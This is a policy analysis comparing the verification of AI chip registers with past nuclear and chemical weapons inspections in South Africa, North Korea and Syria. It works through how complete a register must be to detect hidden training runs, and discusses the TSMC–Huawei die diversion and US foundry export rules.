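Their calculation showed a discrepancy. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, explained why it was hard to resolve. The more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, and the plant had never measured them accurately because the material was worth so little. If the cylinders held 2,000 kg of uranium-235 and the measurements were off by 2%, the balance would be out by 40 kg. The IAEA assumes that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb.

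Inspectors then tried to work out how much the plant could have produced. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it had kept about fifteen years' worth, covering electricity use (from 1980), shutdowns, and which parts of the plant were running. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations among former inspectors, one recalls redoing the plant's history on hand calculators. To check for forgery, the IAEA asked the FBI and agencies in other countries to date samples of the records, and all got the same result.

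After four more visits, the team had reduced the discrepancy enough to conclude that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa declared, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The whole effort took 21 months, according to Stumpf. By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 missions, with more than 150 inspections of individual sites. It had not yet settled a smaller question about a second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium.

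South Africa did not tell inspectors everything. It withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. In 1992 it took inspectors to an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed and were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing, and none had taken place. But Stumpf writes that South Africa had put up the shed in 1987 over one of two shafts drilled for an underground test.

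South African President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the country's nuclear weapons program in March 1993. Stumpf argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this, because its obligations begin when a country joins. Inspectors were already suspicious because South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than it needed for its research reactor. As far as anyone has been able to establish, its list of nuclear material was complete, but the government had kept the material's purpose secret.

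After the disclosure, inspectors compared the numbers on surviving bomb parts with the weapons' logbooks. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, according to the Belfer Center. The country still stores highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA monitors remotely around the clock, according to a government reply on the website People's Assembly.

### Syria: twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to American airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The OPCW has confirmed that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 were destroyed.

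Bashar al-Assad's government amended Syria's chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). An amendment can be an honest correction, and Blix noted that many states make errors in their first reports. In Syria, however, OPCW investigators concluded that the air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah in 2017, so the government had either kept some or made more, as Al-Bab (2025), a blog on the Arab world, explains. The OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had, and suspended its voting rights when it did not.

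The OPCW (2026) reported in March that it had resolved 7 of the 26 questions it had raised about the declaration since 2014. Nineteen remained open, the same number as in 2020, because inspectors had found new problems as quickly as they settled old ones.

Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By November 2025 the OPCW had visited 19 sites, only four of which Syria had declared, and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to the Alma Center's *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. The new government destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes as the first destruction of such weapons there since 2014. In late November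 it destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's state news agency report, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

The inspectors had correctly suspected for more than a decade that the list was incomplete, but they could not find these weapons until a government let them search.

### What chips share with uranium and nerve gas

| What helped inspectors | Example | Do AI chips have it? |
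| --- | --- | --- |
| A lasting physical trace | Isotopes in North Korea's waste | No |
| Production records | South Africa's plant logs | Yes, mostly with companies outside the country under inspection |
| Numbered items | South Africa's bomb parts | Yes, including keys inside many chips |
| A cooperative government | South Africa, and Syria after Assad | Depends on the country |

The greatest disadvantage for inspectors is that chips leave no lasting physical trace. Wipe samples from the floor of an empty data center would not show which chips were there, and the chips' heat and power draw stop when the owner switches them off. Electricity bills last longer, and the inspectors in South Africa used them in a similar way. The 10^26 run at 45 megawatts would use about 97 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, and a utility would have a record of that use, but not of what the chips were computing.

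A finished model is the closest equivalent to North Korea's plutonium sample. If a developer declares a small training run and then releases a model that performs far better than a run that size should allow, either the declaration is wrong or the developer has found a better method. This evidence is much weaker than an isotope measurement because test scores give only a very rough estimate of training compute.

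Production records are more useful for tracking chips than they were for tracking nuclear material. Iraq, North Korea and South Africa made nuclear material in their own plants, so they controlled the evidence of how much they had made. A country that smuggles in Nvidia chips can't destroy the records held by TSMC and Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that covert factories will be unable to make equivalent chips for some years. They conclude that if every new chip went only to monitored sites, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips just once, when an agreement began. China is a partial exception because it makes its own AI chips, and the production records for those are in China.

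Resale is a bigger problem for chip inspectors than for nuclear inspectors, because nuclear material usually changes hands far less often and between fewer owners.

Chip inspectors also have an advantage because chips lose most of their value for frontier training within several years. An inspector in 2026 could largely ignore anything older than Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and a few thousand undeclared H100s will matter less each year. By contrast, South Africa's first bomb-grade uranium, from the late 1970s, would still work in a weapon today, so inspectors had to account for the plant's whole history.

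The nuclear cases suggest that inspectors should pay more attention to how an owner responds to questions about errors in a first declaration than to the errors themselves. North Korea's and South Africa's first accounts both had discrepancies. South Africa handed over logbooks and let inspectors return, while North Korea refused access to the two places that could have resolved the discrepancies. Inspectors looking for chips could apply the same test by asking for a second visit, the electricity bills or the resale invoices. A refusal would show them where to concentrate, though not how many chips were missing.

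They would also face the objection North Korea raised to the use of outside intelligence. Much of the best information about Chinese data centers comes from American satellites and investigators, and Beijing could call any inspection based on it a pretext for spying. Blix answered North Korea that the IAEA could not ignore relevant evidence and would arrange visits to protect legitimate military secrets. North Korea rejected that offer, and the IAEA could not force its way in.

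## Whether a register with missing entries can still work

Several proposals for governing AI would start with a list that might be incomplete, as chemical weapons inspectors did in Syria. A register of AI chips would give each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would check the entries. No government is known to keep such a register for all the AI chips on its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

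### What the proposals would record

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a register might work from the factory onward. An international group of governments would count AI chips where companies make them. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or finer, which efficient AI training requires. Wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, would travel to packaging plants under a chain of custody, and whoever last held a missing wafer would be responsible for it. When a chip reached its final owner, the group would record the chip's unique number and the owner's name in a directory. Owners would report resales and damaged chips.

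Inspectors would use the directory to pick chips at random. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced them. One fingerprint can expose a whole run, so inspectors can get by with few checks. Suppose the 10^26 run uses 32,500 of 20 million registered H100s, or 0.16% of them. The formula for finding replicas among the Super Micro servers applies here too:

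(1 − 0.0016)^1,850 ≈ 5%

1,850 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. Catching a smaller run would take many more checks. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. He thought 232 inspectors could do that, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

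Inspectors can't select a chip that is missing from the directory, so none of this works for it. Shavit acknowledged that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to find or upgrade. Because of those chips, inspectors could be sure of detecting only training runs above a certain size. Makers have since sold tens of millions of H100-equivalents without such a logging system, so that minimum size would be much larger for a directory that started today.

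The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also cover existing chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100 equivalents on its territory, gather the chips in declared sites and hand over a register of their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't keep working chips by reporting them broken. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

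A technical body would coordinate verification under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Both countries would also run their own checks. The council would approve inspections of suspected sites. Because the draft generally requires it to act by consensus, a member under suspicion might be able to block an inspection.

An appendix to the draft sets a timetable for finding clusters of different sizes. For clusters up to 10,000 H100e, the deadlines fall at about the time the cluster could complete a prohibited run:

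| Cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text, but it is probably more realistic, since inspectors would be looking for equipment that fits in a cupboard.

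### Why gaps might be fatal

The argument against a register is that some chips will be missing from it, that the people holding them will be the ones governments most want to watch, and that the missing chips will be enough for a frontier run. If so, the register would cover only owners who were not hiding anything.

Some chips will almost certainly be missing from the register. According to Epoch AI, the median estimate of smuggled compute by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as xAI had at the time. Around a million chips may have no known owner. Some gaps would be innocent, because companies go bankrupt, universities lose track of equipment and small firms sell used servers without telling anyone.

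Whether the missing chips are in the wrong hands depends on which government owners report to. If the register enforces American export law, the missing chips almost always are, because declaring a smuggled chip would amount to a confession. Under a treaty that included China, an owner in China would declare the same chip to Beijing, and buying it broke no Chinese law. An owner who could keep using the chip would have much less reason to hide it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites.

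An amnesty does not stop a government that wants a secret project. That government could leave some of its companies' chips off the register, and foreign inspectors would again have to search for chips that nobody had declared. This is the more serious problem for a treaty, because a state can also supply the building and electricity and help keep the project secret.

### How complete the register would have to be

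The missing chips are clearly enough for a frontier run if someone can bring them together. A register that missed only the smuggled chips, about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, would cover 97% and still leave out about 600,000 of 20 million H100e, 18 times what the 10^26 run needs. To rule out a hidden run by counting alone, the missing chips would have to number fewer than one run requires:

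coverage needed = 1 − (chips for one run ÷ chips in the world)

1 − (32,500 ÷ 20,000,000) ≈ 99.84%

The required coverage depends heavily on the size of the run, and it rises as the world's stock grows. The last column uses 50 million H100e, roughly the stock at the end of 2026:

| 90-day run | H100s needed | Coverage needed, 20 million H100e | Coverage needed, 50 million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
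| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 99.998% | 99.999% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 99.84% | 99.94% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.25 million | 84% | 94% |

A developer willing to spread the 10^26 run over two years would need only about 4,000 H100s, and a register would have to cover 99.98% of the smaller stock to rule that out.

Nobody could currently tell whether a register was that complete, because nobody knows the size of the stock precisely enough. Epoch AI's double-counting of Oracle's chips caused an error of about 5%, and missing just 0.16% of the stock is enough to hide the run. Only the chipmakers' own serial-number records could give a total accurate enough to compare with the register.

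### Scattered, aging and expensive to use

The calculation treats the missing chips as if one person held them all, but the evidence suggests a mixture of a few very large channels and many small ones. If dealers sell about 250 chips at a time, a buyer would need 130 orders to assemble 32,500. The servers in the Super Micro case might be enough on their own, but only if they all went to one customer. Where the chips ended up therefore matters more here than the total number smuggled.

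A developer could also leave the chips scattered and connect them over the internet. Rahman estimates that the cheapest way to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two years, using only sites small enough to escape the draft treaty's register, would take 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each and cost about $3.8 billion. That is about 75,000 chips, almost 19 times as many as a single site would need in the same time, because the chips sit idle so much of the time waiting for data.

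Exposure is also a bigger risk with so many sites. Suppose each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery over the two years, and the chances were independent:

(1 − 0.001)^4,706 ≈ 0.9%

Inspectors would almost certainly find at least one site in the network. That estimate assumes the chances of finding each site are independent, which favors the inspectors, since a careful operator could make the same good disguise work everywhere. Finding one site also wouldn't necessarily expose the others.

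Scattering chips across sites is much less of an obstacle to smaller runs. Rahman puts a 10^25 FLOP run at 34 sites and $31 million, and a 10^24 FLOP run, the draft treaty's limit, at two sites and $1.6 million. If missing chips are spread out, that is somewhat reassuring to a government concerned about 10^26 FLOP runs, but not to one that wants to enforce the treaty's limit.

Missing chips also age while the registered stock grows. If no more chips leaked, the missing 660,000 H100e would fall from 3.3% of a 20-million stock to 1.3% of a 50-million one. Scher and colleagues reject this argument, saying that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion".

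The right measure of a register's gaps depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a rival will reach the frontier in secret, the share of compute that is missing is a reasonable guide. At the growth rate Ansari estimates, frontier training compute rises tenfold in about 20 months. A 90-day run of 10^28 FLOP would need 3.25 million H100s, five times the estimated smuggled stock.

If the government fears a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the absolute number of missing chips matters, and the danger grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years an ability that now takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days would take about 3,600, so the same missing chips could support nine times as many such projects. This is why their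 treaty would also restrict AI research.

Growth in the registered stock helps only if the new chips don't go missing too. If 3% of 30 million new H100e went missing in a year, the undeclared stock would grow by 900,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. The register therefore has to be nearly complete for new chips, even if it never becomes complete for old ones, and that depends on tracking new chips from the factory.

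### What the factory knows: TSMC and Huawei

TSMC has made a very large number of AI chips for Huawei, which US rules have barred it from supplying since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

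The analysis firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through front companies. American officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, a figure of more than 2 million. By the chip speeds that Rahman lists, one die does about 0.3 times as much 16-bit work as an H100:

2,900,000 × 0.3 ≈ 870,000 H100e

That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China, and enough for 27 of the 10^26 runs. It is an upper limit for this number of dies, because packaging ruins some and each finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei has struggled to get.

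TSMC bills its customers for wafers, so it must have known how many it had made. A register built from its factory count would probably have listed all 2.9 million dies, but under the front companies' names and as some less sensitive kind of chip.

### The foundry rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tightened the rules for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and explained why the old warning signs had failed. Foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits. A customer could order a die just below the warning level and have another company combine it with others into a more powerful chip. Contracts could also stop the foundry from examining the customer's confidential design.

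The new rule presumes that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer level or finer is a controlled data center chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or meets conditions for temporary authorization.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
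- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Companies based in China cannot become approved designers, so the foundry can no longer rely on a Chinese customer's description of its own chip. At about the same time, the agency also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

A front company would now have to pass convincingly as Taiwanese or European. Until April 2026, a chip designer based in Taiwan or an allied country qualified by agreeing to supply information about itself, if it had no parent in China. After that, it also had to apply for approval, and its authorization expired 180 days after it applied. Foundries must fill in a questionnaire about such customers, with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether somebody seems to be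 overpaying. A well-prepared shell company could get through the questionnaire, but it would have a harder time with an official review.

For these temporarily authorized designers, foundries must send BIS quarterly reports of product names and quantities sold. This is the closest the US government has come to a factory count, but it leaves out the approved designers, who account for most of the world's AI chips. The reports can help BIS notice an unfamiliar company that suddenly orders many chips, but they don't show how many chips TSMC made for Nvidia, which is the first number a register would need.

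Factory counting has another weakness, similar to the problem of the unmeasured uranium in South Africa's cylinders. Factories scrap dies that fail testing. If a plant tested a million dies and reported that 80% worked when 85% did, 50,000 good chips could leave the plant recorded as scrap. Inspectors would have to watch the testing and the destruction of rejects as well as the production line.

### China's own factories

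China can make chips that no foreign government counts. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made compute through 2025, about 900,000 H100e, probably includes many of the processors built around TSMC dies. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were Huawei's two-die 910C, at about 0.6 H100e each, they would total about 120,000 H100e, enough for almost four of the 10^26 runs.

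In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than the Commerce figure. The figures may cover slightly different chips, but the gap of 100,000 chips is about 60,000 H100e, enough for almost two of the 10^26 runs. Outside estimates of Chinese production are therefore too inaccurate to check a Chinese declaration.

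The draft treaty would put inspectors in the factories or halt production there. It offers an arrangement for Taiwan, which is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the United States and the agency. China would have to consent to inspections of its own plants, which would let foreigners into the industry it most wants to protect from American pressure. Without that consent, chips from Chinese factories would be the register's largest growing gap.

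### How much coverage each purpose needs

A gap that ruins a ban may hardly matter for something less ambitious:

| Purpose | What the register must cover | Approximate share of the world's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing a rival | As many exported chips as possible | No minimum |
| Tracing diverted chips | The first buyer of each chip | About half, if the gaps are random |
| Safety rules for known developers | Nearly everything those developers own or rent | Roughly three quarters |
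| Banning runs above 10^26 FLOP | Nearly every chip in the world | 99.84% to 99.94% |
| Banning runs above 10^24 FLOP | Nearly every chip in the world | More than 99.99% |

A government trying to slow a rival gets some benefit from every diversion it prevents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China. If a register had helped the United States stop half of that smuggling, China would have had about a sixth less compute within its borders. If chips rented abroad are included, the reduction would have been closer to a tenth, and Chinese companies might have made up some of it by renting more.

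Tracing needs only one good entry in a batch of seized chips. If customs officers find ten chips and the register has the first buyer for half of all chips, the chance that at least one leads somewhere is:

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

Gaps in a register are seldom random, because a front company's whole order may be missing or falsely described. Chipmakers already hold most of the records, so a government could get much of a register's benefit by requiring them to report each chip's serial number and first buyer. Investigators would still have to trace each chip through its resales, starting from a buyer who may have lied.

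Rules for known developers, such as the EU's reporting duties, apply to companies whose names are public, so smuggled chips in Shenzhen don't affect whether OpenAI or Google has reported its runs. Five American companies held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and a register of their chips and largest tenants would cover most frontier developers. But the register would have to be thorough about each company. The 10^26 run would take about 2% of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using, so to rule out a hidden run, officials would have to account for more than 98% of those chips and what they were computing.

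Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a declared data center, so that an auditor can later check what ran there. They put undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope". That is reasonable for overseeing a company that declares its data centers, but the hardest part of verifying a treaty is finding compute that hasn't been declared.

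A ban on large training runs needs more coverage than any count of chips is likely to establish, but an incomplete register would still help by changing what inspectors have to prove. Without a register, they would have to show that a hidden cluster had been training a prohibited model, and its owner could claim it was running weather simulations. Under the draft treaty, any unlisted group of more than 16 H100e would be a violation whatever it had been computing, so inspectors would only have to find the chips and check the list.
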